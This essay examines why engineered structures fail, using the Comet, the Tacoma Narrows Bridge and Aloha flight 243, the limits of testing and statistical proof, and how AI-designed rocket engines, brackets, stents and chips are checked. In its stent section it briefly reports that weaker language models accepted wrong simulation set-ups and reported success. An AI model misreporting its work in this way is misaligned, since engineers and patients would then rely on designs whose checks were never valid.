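The 7 per cent in the "unknown" group depends heavily on how the assessor classifies each failure. The Tacoma collapse would fit under "insufficient knowledge", because wind had already wrecked several suspension bridges. It would also fit under "underestimating an influence", because the designer treated wind as a steady push, or under "unknown", because nobody could then calculate the forces on a twisting deck. If an assessor moved a third of the "insufficient knowledge" cases into the "unknown" group,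 that group's share would rise from 7 to 19 per cent.

Duckenfield, a structural engineer with 40 years of experience, collected 32 Irish failures from personal records and interviews with senior colleagues. Contractors caused about 60 per cent of them and designers about 40 per cent. None was a new type of failure. Duckenfield chose the cases partly because their lessons were interesting, which should have favoured unusual failures, so the absence of new types is evidence that they are rare. By the statistical rule of three, which divides three by the number of cases, the true share of new types among such failures is probably below about 9 per cent.

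But Duckenfield notes that Irish structures tend to be smaller and less innovative than those elsewhere. Also, a failure counted as a new type only if present-day theory can't explain it, a test that would exclude the Comet and Tacoma failures.

Surveys of major accidents also mostly attribute them to human error. In *Analysis of Structural Failures*, the engineer David Blockley scored 23 major accidents against a list of possible contributing factors and ranked the accidents by how inevitable they had been. He found that human error of one kind or another was the dominant cause. Blockley relied on his own judgement and scored the accidents after they had happened, so hindsight may have made some of the errors look more obvious than they were.

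Water is the main cause of bridge failures. In a worldwide survey published in 1976, D. W. Smith attributed about half of the failures to floods and foundation movement. Kumalasari Wardhana and Fabian Hadipriono counted 503 failures of American bridges between 1989 and 2000 and again found that floods and riverbed erosion caused about half. They attributed only three to design and five to fatigue in steel.

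Failures caused by an unknown mechanism can go unidentified in a survey. Duckenfield describes an older study, from 1894, in which the Swiss engineer Edouard Elskes listed 42 collapses of iron bridges. Ten happened during construction or dismantling, and nine during load tests, which exposed the weakness before public use did. Foundations accounted for eight and unusual events such as impacts for four. Elskes attributed the other 11 to insufficient strength with no other recognisable cause. That group would have included both simple miscalculations and failures from mechanisms he had never heard of.

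Scheer's *Failed Bridges* (2010) covers bridges from the early nineteenth century onwards and often links failures of newer ones to complicated construction methods and dynamic effects. The Happy Pontist's (2010) review of the book, on a bridge engineer's blog, quotes Scheer's opinion that more detailed calculation would have prevented hardly any of today's failures, because the engineers had never considered some possibility or had been rash.

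Scheer's opinion is compatible with the low figure from Zurich, because mechanisms that nobody understands are much rarer than mechanisms that a particular design team did not consider. Most surveys have no heading for failures caused by an overlooked mechanism and spread them among "insufficient knowledge", "underestimating an influence" and "carelessness". A survey that reports 7 per cent unknown could therefore include several times as many failures from mechanisms that the review did not cover.

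### A great bridge failure every 30 years?

In 1977 Paul Sibly, who had just written a doctoral thesis on predicting structural failures, and A. C. Walker, Sibly's supervisor, offered an explanation for the most spectacular cases. They argued that engineers develop a successful type of bridge, make it longer and lighter, and eventually push it into conditions where the old design method no longer works. The failures also seemed to come about 30 years apart:

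| Year | Bridge | Type | What went wrong | Years since previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, Britain | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties | Girders buckled sideways | |
| 1879 | Tay, Britain | Truss | Wind overcame weak cross-bracing | 32 |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Cantilever | Compressed members buckled | 28 |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Suspension | Deck fluttered | 33 |
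| 1970 | Milford Haven, Britain, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Thin plates buckled | 30 |

Sibly and Walker's explanation was that some factor hardly matters in the early, small examples of a type but becomes critical as the type grows. Buckling can be such a factor. If a designer doubles every dimension of a bridge, its weight rises eightfold but the cross-section of each part only fourfold, so the stress from its own weight doubles. The stress at which a strut of the same proportions buckles does not change. A margin of 4 against buckling therefore falls to 2, and another doubling reduces it to 1, at which point the bridge can barely support itself. The idea is centuries old. In a 2006 article for AISC, the American steel construction institute, Henry Petroski recalls Galileo's stories of ships and obelisks that broke after their builders had scaled them up from smaller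 successes.

The Dee Bridge also shows how precedent can lead a reviewer to set aside a sound doubt. The government inspector who passed it in 1846 opposed this kind of trussed girder but virtually admitted to approving the bridge because so many similar ones appeared to be working, according to the engineering historian James Sutherland (quoted by Petroski in American Scientist, 2004).

The regular spacing of the dates is weaker evidence of a cycle than it looks. If such failures happened at random, about once every 31 years on average, the chance of four gaps in a row falling between 28 and 33 years would be about 1 in 75,000. But this calculation would be fair only if Sibly and Walker had fixed their list before looking at the dates. Brady reports in *The 30-year failure cycle* that they examined 143 accidents, and a regular sequence is much easier to find among so many. The 1854 collapse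 of the Wheeling Bridge, which had the longest span in the world when it opened in 1849, fits the explanation well but does not fit the spacing.

Some of the listed bridges also fit the explanation poorly. According to Petroski, none of the Tay Bridge's individual spans exceeded what engineers had already built, and the president of the court of inquiry called the structure "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained". The Quebec bridge would have had the longest cantilever span in the world, but a royal commission also found that its design and construction were disorganised. The Quebec bridge and the two box-girder bridges fell during construction, before they entered service.

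Events since 1977 have tested the pattern. In 1993 Petroski extended it and suggested that the next major failure would come around 2000, most likely in a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from straight cables attached to towers. The forecast was specific enough that the Geophysical Institute in Alaska reassured its readers that the local cable-stayed bridge would almost certainly not be the one to fail. Engineers were making these bridges longer and did not fully understand the cable vibrations they had encountered, but they fitted dampers, and no major cable-stayed bridge collapsed around 2000.

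Petroski then proposed as candidates two footbridges that swayed under pedestrians, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris in 1999 and London's Millennium Bridge in 2000. The Paris bridge closed on its opening day after moving about 2 cm, although engineers had tested it with 150 people dancing to a beat. Both bridges fit Sibly and Walker's explanation, since sideways footsteps had mattered little in shorter, stiffer footbridges. But they do not confirm the forecast, which was for a catastrophe in a different type of bridge. If a closure can count as a failure and the type of bridge can be changed after the forecast, almost any decade would contain a suitable event.

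The major bridge disasters since then have mostly had familiar causes. Petroski left out the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis, which fell in 2007, because its designers had simply made some connecting plates too thin. Corrosion weakened the Genoa motorway bridge that fell in 2018, and a ship struck the Baltimore bridge that fell in 2024.

Sibly and Walker called the 30-year interval a point for discussion rather than a serious observation, and suggested that it might reflect a gap in communication between generations of engineers. They were right to be cautious, because their explanation of why stretched designs fail is much better supported than the interval. Brady reports that Petroski still considers a cable-stayed bridge the most likely candidate for a failure around 2030.

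### Aloha Airlines flight 243

Sibly and Walker thought that engineers forget the limits of their methods, which implies that better memory would help. In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), the sociologist John Downer argues that some failures would happen even if engineers forgot nothing. His main example is a Boeing 737 that lost part of its roof over Hawaii on 28 April 1988.

Aloha Airlines flight 243 was at 24,000 feet when an 18-foot section of the cabin tore away. Flight attendant Clarabelle Lansing was swept out and died, and 65 other people were injured. The pilots managed to land.

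On early 737s, glue and rivets together held the overlapping sheets of the cabin's skin. The glue came on a tape that workers had to keep cold until they used it. The tape collected moisture if it was too cold and began to set early if it was too warm, so some joints bonded badly. Salt water got into gaps in the Aloha aircraft's joints, corroded the metal and forced the sheets apart. The rivets then had to carry more of the load, and fatigue cracks formed around their holes.

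Boeing had planned for cracks in the skin. Metal straps divided it into panels 10 inches square, and engineers expected a running crack to turn when it reached a strap, opening a small flap that would let the air out gradually. They allowed for a crack up to 40 inches long and tested the idea by driving two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section of cabin. The skin flapped open as predicted. They also believed that cracks would grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them before they reached 40 inches.

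In the Aloha aircraft, tiny cracks had formed at many neighbouring rivet holes in the same row. They joined almost at once into a single crack longer than 40 inches, which the straps could not stop.

Boeing had also tested half of a fuselage section for fatigue through 150,000 pressure cycles, twice the number it planned for an aircraft's life, without any major cracks. The Aloha aircraft had made about 90,000 flights. But the test section was new, properly glued and kept in a dry laboratory, while the airliner was 19 years old, badly bonded and based in the salty air of the islands. As with the Comet, the test section lasted longer because it differed from the aircraft in service.

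Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one that happens because an engineering belief turns out to be false even though people had good reasons to hold it. It differs from the sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accident", in which several small faults combine by chance in a complicated system, as at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. That combination is unlikely to happen twice, but a false belief affects every aircraft of the same design, so an epistemic accident is likely to recur, as it did with the second Comet, until somebody finds the mistake. Epistemic accidents also teach engineers something new, and are more likely when a design is very innovative.

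Engineers have to act on beliefs about how a structure behaves, and even the best of these beliefs are uncertain. Tests cannot remove the uncertainty, because the people who design them have to decide which features of the real world matter, and they could be wrong about that too. Some accidents will therefore come from beliefs that were reasonable but false.

This shows that epistemic accidents are possible and, over enough designs, practically certain, but not how common they are. Downer accepts this limit, calling them a subset of accidents and attributing many or most accidents to organisational errors.

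### Were there warnings?

The main difficulty for Downer's account of Aloha is that there were warnings. Boeing had known for years that the early glued joints could come apart and corrode. In 1987, the FAA ordered inspections of only some of the joints that Boeing wanted airlines to check. The National Transportation Safety Board criticised the FAA for this, and blamed the airline's maintenance programme for failing to detect the damage.

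Downer replies that people can usually recognise warnings only after an accident. Every working aircraft has many small faults, and inspectors who saw the cracks would not have known that cracks in a row could suddenly join up. Downer also notes the airline's protest that it had complied with all FAA orders. The Aloha accident is meant as an illustration, so the general argument would hold even if the example failed.

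The reply holds for the straps, which engineers had good reason to trust because the blade tests supported them. It does not hold for the glued joints, which were much less reasonable to trust once the manufacturer had recommended inspecting them. If the airline and the FAA had acted fully on that recommendation, inspectors would probably have found the damage, even if no one understood how the cracks could join. Aloha was therefore partly an epistemic accident and partly an ordinary failure of maintenance and regulation.

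In *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, Downer (2019) concedes that any single example of an epistemic accident is open to dispute. The Fukushima nuclear accident looks like one if engineers needed only to use the best knowledge of earthquakes available when they designed the plant, but less like one if the operator should have updated the plant as that knowledge improved. Epistemic accidents are hard to count because two careful investigators could classify the same accident differently.

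The category excludes some accidents. Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* attributes the two 737 MAX crashes to avoidable design faults. It also describes as avoidable the January 2024 accident in which a panel blew out of another 737 MAX, apparently because workers had left out bolts.

### Why airliners are so reliable anyway

Airliners almost never fall apart, which is surprising if tests and calculations are always uncertain. Regulators expect an airliner's critical systems to fail less than once in a billion flight hours, and the service records of most modern types are consistent with this. Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that this reliability owes little to the calculations.

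The explanation is that new airliners closely resemble earlier ones. The FAA looks at how earlier aircraft performed, concludes that the changes will do no harm, and assumes that the new model will be about as reliable. Manufacturers also change their designs slowly. They did not adopt electronic flight controls or new composite materials in airliners until military aircraft had used them for decades, even though these could have saved fuel. Large fleets then fly for many millions of hours, which exposes rare problems, and investigators work out the cause of each one. Their findings still apply to the next model because it is similar.

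People inside the industry give a similar account. *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, by McCormick, Graydon and colleagues (a retired certification specialist and NASA researchers), attributes much of aviation's success to lessons from experience. In one example, an airliner's four separate generator controllers were installed close together beneath a galley, and an overflowing sink flooded them all at once. The paper warns that novel aircraft such as electric air taxis may have unknown hazards, and recommends introducing them gradually in places where a failure would do less harm.

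Downer uses Concorde, the supersonic airliner, to show what happens without this accumulated experience. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003. One crashed, near Paris in 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners.

That is probably right, but a single crash is weak evidence. An ordinary airliner with one fatal crash per million flights would have about a 5 per cent chance of at least one such crash in 50,000 flights. The danger was also partly visible before the crash. Debris from a burst tyre punctured the fuel tank of the Concorde that crashed, and tyre debris had already punctured another Concorde's tanks in 1979.

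Roughly 20 new or heavily revised types of large airliner have entered service since 1980, and regulators grounded two of them worldwide, the 787 and the 737 MAX, within two years of their first passenger flights. In both cases, engineers knew about the hazard but misjudged how likely or how serious it was. The record of other new types is more reassuring. The Boeing 777, for example, flew for 18 years before its first fatal crash.

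Downer's argument applies less well to bridges and ships, because their builders make fewer copies of each design. The closest comparison may be nuclear reactors. Only about 400 were operating before the Fukushima accident in 2011, and their designs varied widely. Downer cites an estimate of one serious meltdown in about 3,000 reactor-years, a much higher rate than official assessments predicted. The designer of a record-breaking bridge has even less experience to draw on.

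### A rough estimate

Records of American bridges allow a rough estimate of how often ordinary structures fail in this way. The United States had about 590,000 highway bridges in the 1990s, so Wardhana and Hadipriono's 12 years of records cover about 7 million years of bridge use. They attributed eight failures to design or steel fatigue, which is about one per 900,000 years of use, or one bridge in 12,000 over a 75-year life. Some of those eight were probably ordinary mistakes, and some failures they attributed to other causes may have involved a mechanism that design review missed. Even if the true number were several times higher, such failures would still be very rare.

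The evidence on designs far beyond precedent comes from small groups. Wind moved the decks of at least five suspension bridges that opened in the United States between 1937 and 1940, and one of them, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, collapsed. Two of about 20 new airliner types were grounded soon after entering service, though most of those types stayed fairly close to precedent. The welded merchant ships were copies of a few designs, so their fractures are better evidence of the risk to each ship than of the risk to a new design.

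A reasonable guess from these numbers is that between a few per cent and 20 per cent of designs well beyond precedent develop serious problems their reviewers did not expect, and that most of these problems do not lead to collapse. The range is wide because the groups are small and include designs that became known because of their problems. Reviewers also keep no list of the designs they considered unprecedented at approval, and after a failure almost any design looks unprecedented in some respect.

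## Which checks would have found these flaws, and what can testing not show?

Engineers could have exposed the flaws in the Comet, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge and the welded ships with tests that were possible at the time and cost far less than the failures. But they would have had to suspect how each design could fail, or reproduce service conditions very closely. And no affordable test could show that a failure is rare enough for airline travel.

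### Three checks that nobody made in time

The table lists the cheapest check that would probably have convinced the designers. The costs are rough estimates.

| Structure | Check | When it was possible | Cost of the check | Cost of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Repeated pressure on a complete, unused cabin | Between the first flight in 1949 and passenger service in 1952 | One airframe, a tank and a few months | 56 lives, and over four years without regular passenger service |
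| Tacoma Narrows Bridge | Wind tunnel test of a model deck section that could twist | 1938, before construction | A model and some weeks in a university laboratory | A $6.4 million bridge |
| Welded ships | Breaking notched bars of hull steel at winter temperatures | Before the first ship | A few small bars from each batch of steel | Eight ships, 26 lives and repairs to hundreds of hulls |

The Royal Aircraft Establishment set up the Comet test in less than two months. Its director ordered the test on 18 April 1954, and loading began early in June, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report. The cabin lasted 3,060 flights. A later Comet cabin, tested without wing loads, had its first visible crack at 5,248. Either result would have been too far below the 10,000 flights de Havilland wanted for the company to blame bad luck.

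Strain gauges at the window corners would have been even cheaper, but the stress might have been high in many parts of the cabin, and fitting gauges to all of them would have taken a long time. The Farnborough engineers fitted theirs only after the tank test had shown them where to look. Even then, De Havilland doubted the readings, which were much easier to dispute than a burst cabin.

The price of a test can be compared with the expected loss from the failure it might reveal. If the bridge's designers had put the chance of the wind destroying it at only 1 per cent, the expected loss would have been $64,000 (1 per cent of $6.4 million). Testing one small model would almost certainly have cost less. Acting on the result might have cost much more, since going back to the original design with deep trusses would have added about $4.6 million.

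Tests on notched bars would have shown that much of the ships' steel was brittle. But the National Bureau of Standards thought most hot-rolled steel was equally sensitive to notches, so rejecting it all could have halted the shipbuilding programme. Engineers also had no pass mark for the test. They could still have ranked the plates, put the toughest ones around the hatches, and rounded the hatch corners in response to the poor results.

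The table makes the checks look more worthwhile than they were because it leaves out the tests that would have found nothing. In 1950 nobody knew that cabin fatigue mattered more than flutter, engine fires or faulty controls, so De Havilland would have had to pay for a whole programme of tests. It did test every part of the cabin structure, but mostly for strength.

### Aimed tests and open-ended tests

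In an aimed test, engineers choose a failure mechanism and measure how close the structure comes to it. Breaking a notched bar, for example, shows how steel behaves at a notch and almost nothing else about the ship. In an open-ended test, engineers reproduce service as closely as they can and see what breaks.

The Comet tank test was partly open-ended because engineers were looking for fatigue but did not have to guess which part would crack first or allow for the outward bending of the skin.

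An open-ended test works only if the test article, the loads and the surroundings all match those in service. De Havilland's front section did not match the aircraft in use, because an earlier strength test had stretched its metal. The Boeing 787 battery test fell short partly because it took place at a normal temperature rather than at the battery's temperature limit.

Even the tank test left out buffeting by irregular airflow, the varying loads of take-off and landing, and engine vibration. All of these add to fatigue, so the test overstated the cabin's life, but nobody could say exactly by how much.

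Tests differ from service, and it is hard to know which differences matter. Downer calls this the problem of relevance. To check that a jet engine can survive hitting birds, for example, engineers fire dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones lose moisture, but specialists still argue about which type of bird to use, how many, and how fast to fire them.

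Even an open-ended test can miss a failure mechanism that its designers did not consider. For example, if an engineer mounts a model bridge deck in a wind tunnel so that it can move up and down but not twist, the engineer could test it at every wind speed without learning that the deck will flutter in twisting.

Designs also differ in how long they take to test. A cabin goes through one large pressure cycle per flight, so tests in a tank can reproduce years of flying in weeks. The time needed to test software also depends on how often it receives inputs. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a program that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that receives one input a month needs about 16 days of testing,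 while one that receives ten inputs a second, as flight controls do, needs 1.14 million years.

Corrosion depends on elapsed time rather than the number of flights, so pressurizing a test fuselage more rapidly does not speed it up. Boeing's fatigue test of the 737 fuselage therefore did not reveal that joints could corrode as they did in the Aloha aircraft.

### What a record without failures proves

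If a structure fails at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−rn). When r is 3/n, this chance is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent. So engineers who have seen no failures in n hours can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Drug researchers also use this result, called the rule of three, for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

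By 8 April 1954 the Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours. Had none of them crashed, that record would have shown only that the crash rate was probably below one in about 8,000 hours. The actual rate, counting only the crashes off Elba and near Naples, was one in 12,500 hours. At that rate, a fleet has about a 14 per cent chance of flying 25,000 hours without a crash, so a clean record would not have ruled out an aircraft as dangerous as the Comet.

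The rule also understates the risk of fatigue failure, because the failure rate rises with age. The Comet lost off Elba had carried the type's first fare-paying passengers, yet it had flown only 3,681 hours. Adding up the hours of many young aircraft doesn't show how an old one will behave. Butler and Finelli similarly argue that if software's failure rate changes with time, engineers have to measure it at each stage, which takes even more testing.

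The rule requires 3 billion hours without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a billion hours. One specimen would have to run nonstop for about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years.

Other researchers give different totals because they ask different questions. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission runs for 10 billion hours, on average, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected time to the first failure is 114 years. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists the same obstacle for driverless cars, which have to drive a very long distance without failures before the record is convincing.

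Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a total of 1 billion hours by asking how long a system will probably keep working. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees t₀ hours without a failure should expect another t hours without one with this probability:

t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A billion hours without a failure therefore gives only an even chance of another billion.

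After the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had stood for four months, the formula would have given it an even chance of standing for four more and about a 3 per cent chance of standing for another ten years. Those odds would be absurdly pessimistic for an ordinary bridge, because engineers know that most bridges stand for decades. Littlewood and Strigini argue that confidence that a system will fail very rarely comes almost entirely from such earlier knowledge. Someone who wants to show that a system will probably run for a million hours, but can test it for only a thousand, must be almost certain of it before the test begins.

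That belief usually comes from precedent, which is weaker evidence than it seems. If a method has succeeded in all n previous uses and the observer knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will succeed again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is therefore 1/12, or about 8 per cent. Engineers usually know much more than the number of successes, so this figure is too high for a familiar design. It could be too low for a novel one, because the formula assumes that the new design belongs in the same group as the old ones.

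*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) makes that kind of assumption explicit for driverless cars. In its example, a car has driven safely through autumn and winter and must now drive the same roads in spring and summer. Assessors state how confident they are that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old, and combine this with the failure-free runs in each season. A welded ship that had crossed the Atlantic safely all summer faced the opposite change, so those crossings were poor evidence that it would be safe in January.

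### Backups and spare load paths

Engineers rely on backups because no test can show a failure rate as low as one in a billion. If one pump has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in an hour, two independent pumps have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing in that hour. It is feasible to show the rate for one pump by testing, since by the rule of three that takes about 30,000 hours without a failure. Engineers can then calculate the rate for both pumps, which is too low to test directly.

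Redundancy works only if the backups fail independently. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes three cases in which a single cause defeated all of them. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean, though the crew restarted them and landed safely. The industry had thought the loss of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1989 an engine exploded on a United Airlines DC-10 and the fragments cut all three hydraulic systems. In 1996 a software error shut down both the guidance computer of the first Ariane 5 rocket and its identical backup.

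In a fail-safe structure such as the Boeing 707, other members can carry the load if one breaks, and the design stops or turns a running crack. Riveted joints did the same to cracks in the hulls of the welded ships. The FAA contrasts fail-safe design with the safe-life approach used for the Comet, in which engineers decide how many flights a critical part can safely make and repair or replace it when it reaches that limit. The safe-life approach depends on getting that limit right.

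A spare member can also hide the damage, as the Lockheed Electra's unbroken engine mounts did. Downer describes a similar worry about the Boeing 737's rudder controls. In 1995 the FAA pointed out that one of two moving parts was a rarely used backup. The backup could fail unnoticed and leave the aircraft depending on the other part for a long time.

Damage-tolerant design therefore adds inspection. Engineers assume that cracks exist, calculate how fast they grow, and schedule inspections to find them before they become dangerous. They can't forbid cracks because most aircraft develop them, as the advisers to the Comet inquiry noted.

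Withey estimated that the crack in the Comet that crashed off Elba was about 6 mm long some 170 flights before the crash. If inspectors could reliably find a crack of that size, giving them two chances to do so would have meant inspecting the area every 85 flights, or about every six weeks at the rate that aircraft flew. They would also have needed a way to see through the reinforcing plate that covered the crack. If the stress had been a quarter lower, an inspection about every 350 flights would have been enough.

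The approach still depends on knowing how cracks grow, and Boeing's assumption about crack growth proved wrong in the Aloha aircraft. Designing a structure to tolerate cracks also does not protect it against flutter, which can destroy it even if it is undamaged.

### The first years of service as a test

Even after good testing, early service exposes a structure to conditions that nobody thought to reproduce. Manufacturers can limit the harm by first putting only a few copies into service, on light duties and fitted with instruments. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisit their earlier paper and repeat its suggestion that some systems could meet a less strict requirement at the start of their operating life. Society would then decide openly how much risk to accept, instead of relying on evidence that cannot support the stated level of dependability.

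A short trial in service works best for flaws that appear early. The Comet that crashed off Elba had been in service for about 20 months, so a short trial would have found nothing. An airline could have used one Comet only for freight and kept it well ahead of the others in number of flights. The six crew would still have been in danger, but the 29 passengers would not.

Testing and early use also find the most common faults first. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers removed bugs from a program one at a time. After the first repair it still failed on 98 per cent of inputs, after the third on 0.26 per cent and after the sixth on 0.08 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Structures can also have flaws that rarely cause failure. The *MOL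 Comfort* sailed for years before it met the combination of load and hull strength that broke it.

Measurements help only if someone acts on them. At Tacoma, engineers measured the deck's movement for much of the summer while traffic kept crossing. They were working on a fix, but the toll authority could have closed the bridge in strong winds until they installed it. This would have protected drivers, though not the bridge.

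The clearest neglected warning was the buckling in the bottom plates of the *MOL Comfort*. An engineer who looked for its cause might have discovered how little reserve strength the hull had. The companies responsible for the 787 battery responded to the two incidents during its development by fixing what they thought had caused each one, but this did not establish whether one overheating cell could make the others overheat.

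The Calcutta crash of May 1953 is a more doubtful case. The Indian inquiry blamed the storm but recommended a closer study of the wreckage to find which part had failed first. The British court later saw no good reason to question that finding, and the official cause has never changed.

When exhaust from the jet engines cracked the Comet's skin, De Havilland and the airline inspected every aircraft and repaired the cracks, which gave no further trouble. But workers had also made small cracks around the roof aerial windows of the Elba aircraft while building it. They drilled a hole one-sixteenth of an inch (1.6 mm) wide at the end of each crack to blunt the tip, which normally stops a crack spreading. This was standard practice where the stress was low, and the company believed it was low there.

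Investigators later found that one of these cracks had grown past its hole in service. It did not cause the crash, but normal practice was to treat a crack that kept spreading after a repair as a major concern that might require a redesign. Nobody had noticed the growth, and the inquiry could not find the approval note that should have recorded the repair.

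## What engineering designs does AI produce now, and how are they checked?

By late 2026, AI and other automated methods can design rocket engines, spacecraft brackets, radio chips and medical implants with little human help. Engineers check these designs mainly by simulating them, then building and testing the products. This is practical because the products are small and a failed test costs little. No airliner, road bridge or merchant ship designed mainly by AI seems to have entered service.

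People use "AI-generated" for several methods. Engineers can write formulas and manufacturing limits into a program that works out a shape. An optimiser can adjust a shape repeatedly until its simulated weight or stress stops falling. A neural network can learn from thousands of simulated examples to predict how a new shape will perform. An AI agent, a language model that can operate other software, can run a design program and a simulator much as an engineer would. The method matters to a reviewer because the reasons for a design are harder to find among the millions of numbers in a neural network than in a program's formulas.

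### Rocket engines from coded rules

LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, has fired dozens of automatically designed rocket engines. Its program, Noyron, takes specifications such as thrust and propellants and generates a design for a complete engine that a metal 3D printer can make.

News reports usually describe Noyron as AI, but it seems to consist mainly of coded rules. Digital Engineering 24/7 calls it a deterministic model, meaning that the same specification always gives the same engine. 3D ADEPT reports that its developer, LEAP 71, writes engineering knowledge and rules of thumb about physics directly into algorithms. Fast Company Middle East reports that Noyron is "learning from data" fed back from tests, which sounds like machine learning, but in one documented example LEAP 71 revised the program itself after a test.

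That test, in June 2024, was the first firing of an engine that burned kerosene with liquid oxygen. Airborne Engineering's *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024), a note from the English test site, records a long burn and a thrust of 5 kN, enough to lift about half a tonne. According to TCT Magazine, the engine ran at around 140°C, cooler than LEAP 71 expected. LEAP 71 then updated Noyron's thermal models. A similar error in the other direction could have damaged the engine.

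Hours before that firing, some of the team worried that metal powder left over from printing might be blocking the engine's very thin channels, TCT Magazine reported. The worry was about the printing rather than the shape Noyron had generated, so a reviewer could not have settled it by studying the design alone.

LEAP 71 later fired two larger methane engines, each with a thrust of 20 kN. They went from specification to ignition in less than three weeks, according to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*. The one with the usual bell-shaped nozzle ran steadily at its intended pressure and thrust, with a combustion efficiency above 93 per cent.

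The other was an aerospike, in which the exhaust flows along the outside of a central spike instead of through a bell. It reached its full pressure of 50 bar, but start-up problems limited it to one burn. An earlier 5 kN aerospike, made with help from the German laser research institute Fraunhofer ILT, had also fired successfully.

The bell-nozzle engines are of a size and type that engineers have built for decades. The aerospikes have less precedent. Engineers have tested such engines on the ground since the 1960s, but rockets have continued to use bell nozzles, partly because the spike sits in the hot gas and is hard to cool. Aspire Space (2026), which is developing a reusable spacecraft, announced in March that a 200 kN Noyron aerospike had been built and would be fired later that year.

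That is ten times the thrust of the methane engines, and a larger engine can fail in new ways. Pressure oscillations, which draw energy from the burning fuel much as flutter draws energy from the wind, tend to be harder to control in larger chambers. In the 1960s the makers of the F-1 engine, which powered the Saturn V Moon rocket, needed about 2,000 full-scale firings to cure them.

The firings are better evidence for Noyron than for any one engine, because LEAP 71 deliberately makes each design different. Even if 36 different engines had all fired without a serious failure, the chance that the next design fails could still be as high as 8 per cent, by the rule of three. The tests are also short, while a reusable engine has to survive many starts, each of which heats and cools its walls and can make fatigue cracks grow. A short firing would not expose this, just as the Comet's pressure test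 did not expose fatigue in its cabin.

### Brackets, stents and chips

NASA has used optimisers to design structural parts since at least 2023. Ryan McClelland, an engineer at the Goddard Space Flight Center, specifies where a part must connect and what loads it must carry, and commercial software generates the rest, often in shapes that look like bone or roots. NASA's 2023 article *NASA Turns to AI to Design Mission Hardware* reports that these "evolved structures" weigh up to two-thirds less than ordinary parts and can go from design to finished part in a week.

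In McClelland's analysis, stress concentrations were also much lower than in parts designed by people. That is plausible, because an optimiser can thicken the metal wherever the simulation shows high stress. But the software sometimes made parts too thin, so a person still had to check them. The shapes are unusual, but the metals are ordinary and engineers know the launch loads well. They can also test a finished bracket directly against the main danger by shaking it on a vibration table before it flies.

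AI agents can now change a design more freely than an optimiser. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes an agent that redesigned a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that holds an artery open. The agent could change about 1,650 values in the computer model of the stent but run only 15 simulations. Changing one value at a time would take about 1,650 simulations just to see the effect of each. The agent instead used each simulation's results to decide what to change next.

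The researchers wanted to reduce the stent's strain (how far the metal stretches), and the agent lowered it by a third for $19 of language model use. That improvement was about ten times larger than the shift that rebuilding the computer model can cause. Tosca, an industrial optimiser, cut the original stent's strain by only a tenth before it stopped improving, but it reached 20 per cent below the original when it started from a shape the agent had redesigned. So the agent was better at changing the basic shape, and the optimiser was useful for refining it.

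A person still had to set up the simulation, because weaker language models accepted wrong set-ups and reported success. A simulation with the wrong loads or supports can make a dangerous design look safe, and the agent would then optimize the design for the wrong target. Even a correct set-up can leave something out. Magnesium stents, for example, are meant to dissolve in the body, so their life also depends on corrosion, which the strain does not measure directly.

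Radio chips are probably the hardest designs to explain. In December 2024, Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton University and colleagues published a method in *Nature Communications* for designing the metal patterns that guide high-frequency signals. A neural network predicted each pattern's behavior far faster than a conventional simulation could, which let the program search a huge number of patterns. Even a grid of 16 by 16 squares, each either metal or empty, allows about 10⁷⁷ patterns.

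Many of the results look random, and Sengupta said that people could not really understand them. The researchers made some of the chips and measured their performance. The measurements show that a chip works at the frequencies and temperatures tested, even if no one can explain its layout. The method also produced some designs that did not work, and the team stressed that human designers still had to correct it.

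Neural networks are also starting to replace some structural simulations. PhysicsX, a London company, trained a network on tens of thousands of simulations of airflow and stress in generic shapes, according to Aviation Week's *Physics-Based AI Promises To Accelerate Aerospace Design Optimization*. The network predicts the result for a new shape without solving the underlying equations, and customers can tune it with their own simulations. Its predictions are most trustworthy for shapes like those in the training set, just as precedent is most reliable for designs like earlier ones.

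| Design | Method | Main check on the design | How far beyond precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kN bell-nozzle engine | Coded rules | Short firings | Little, in size or type |
| 20 kN aerospike engine | Coded rules | One burn | Further, in type |
| NASA brackets | Optimiser | Stress analysis, vibration tests | Mainly in shape |
| Magnesium stent | AI agent | Simulation | Moderate, starting from an existing stent |
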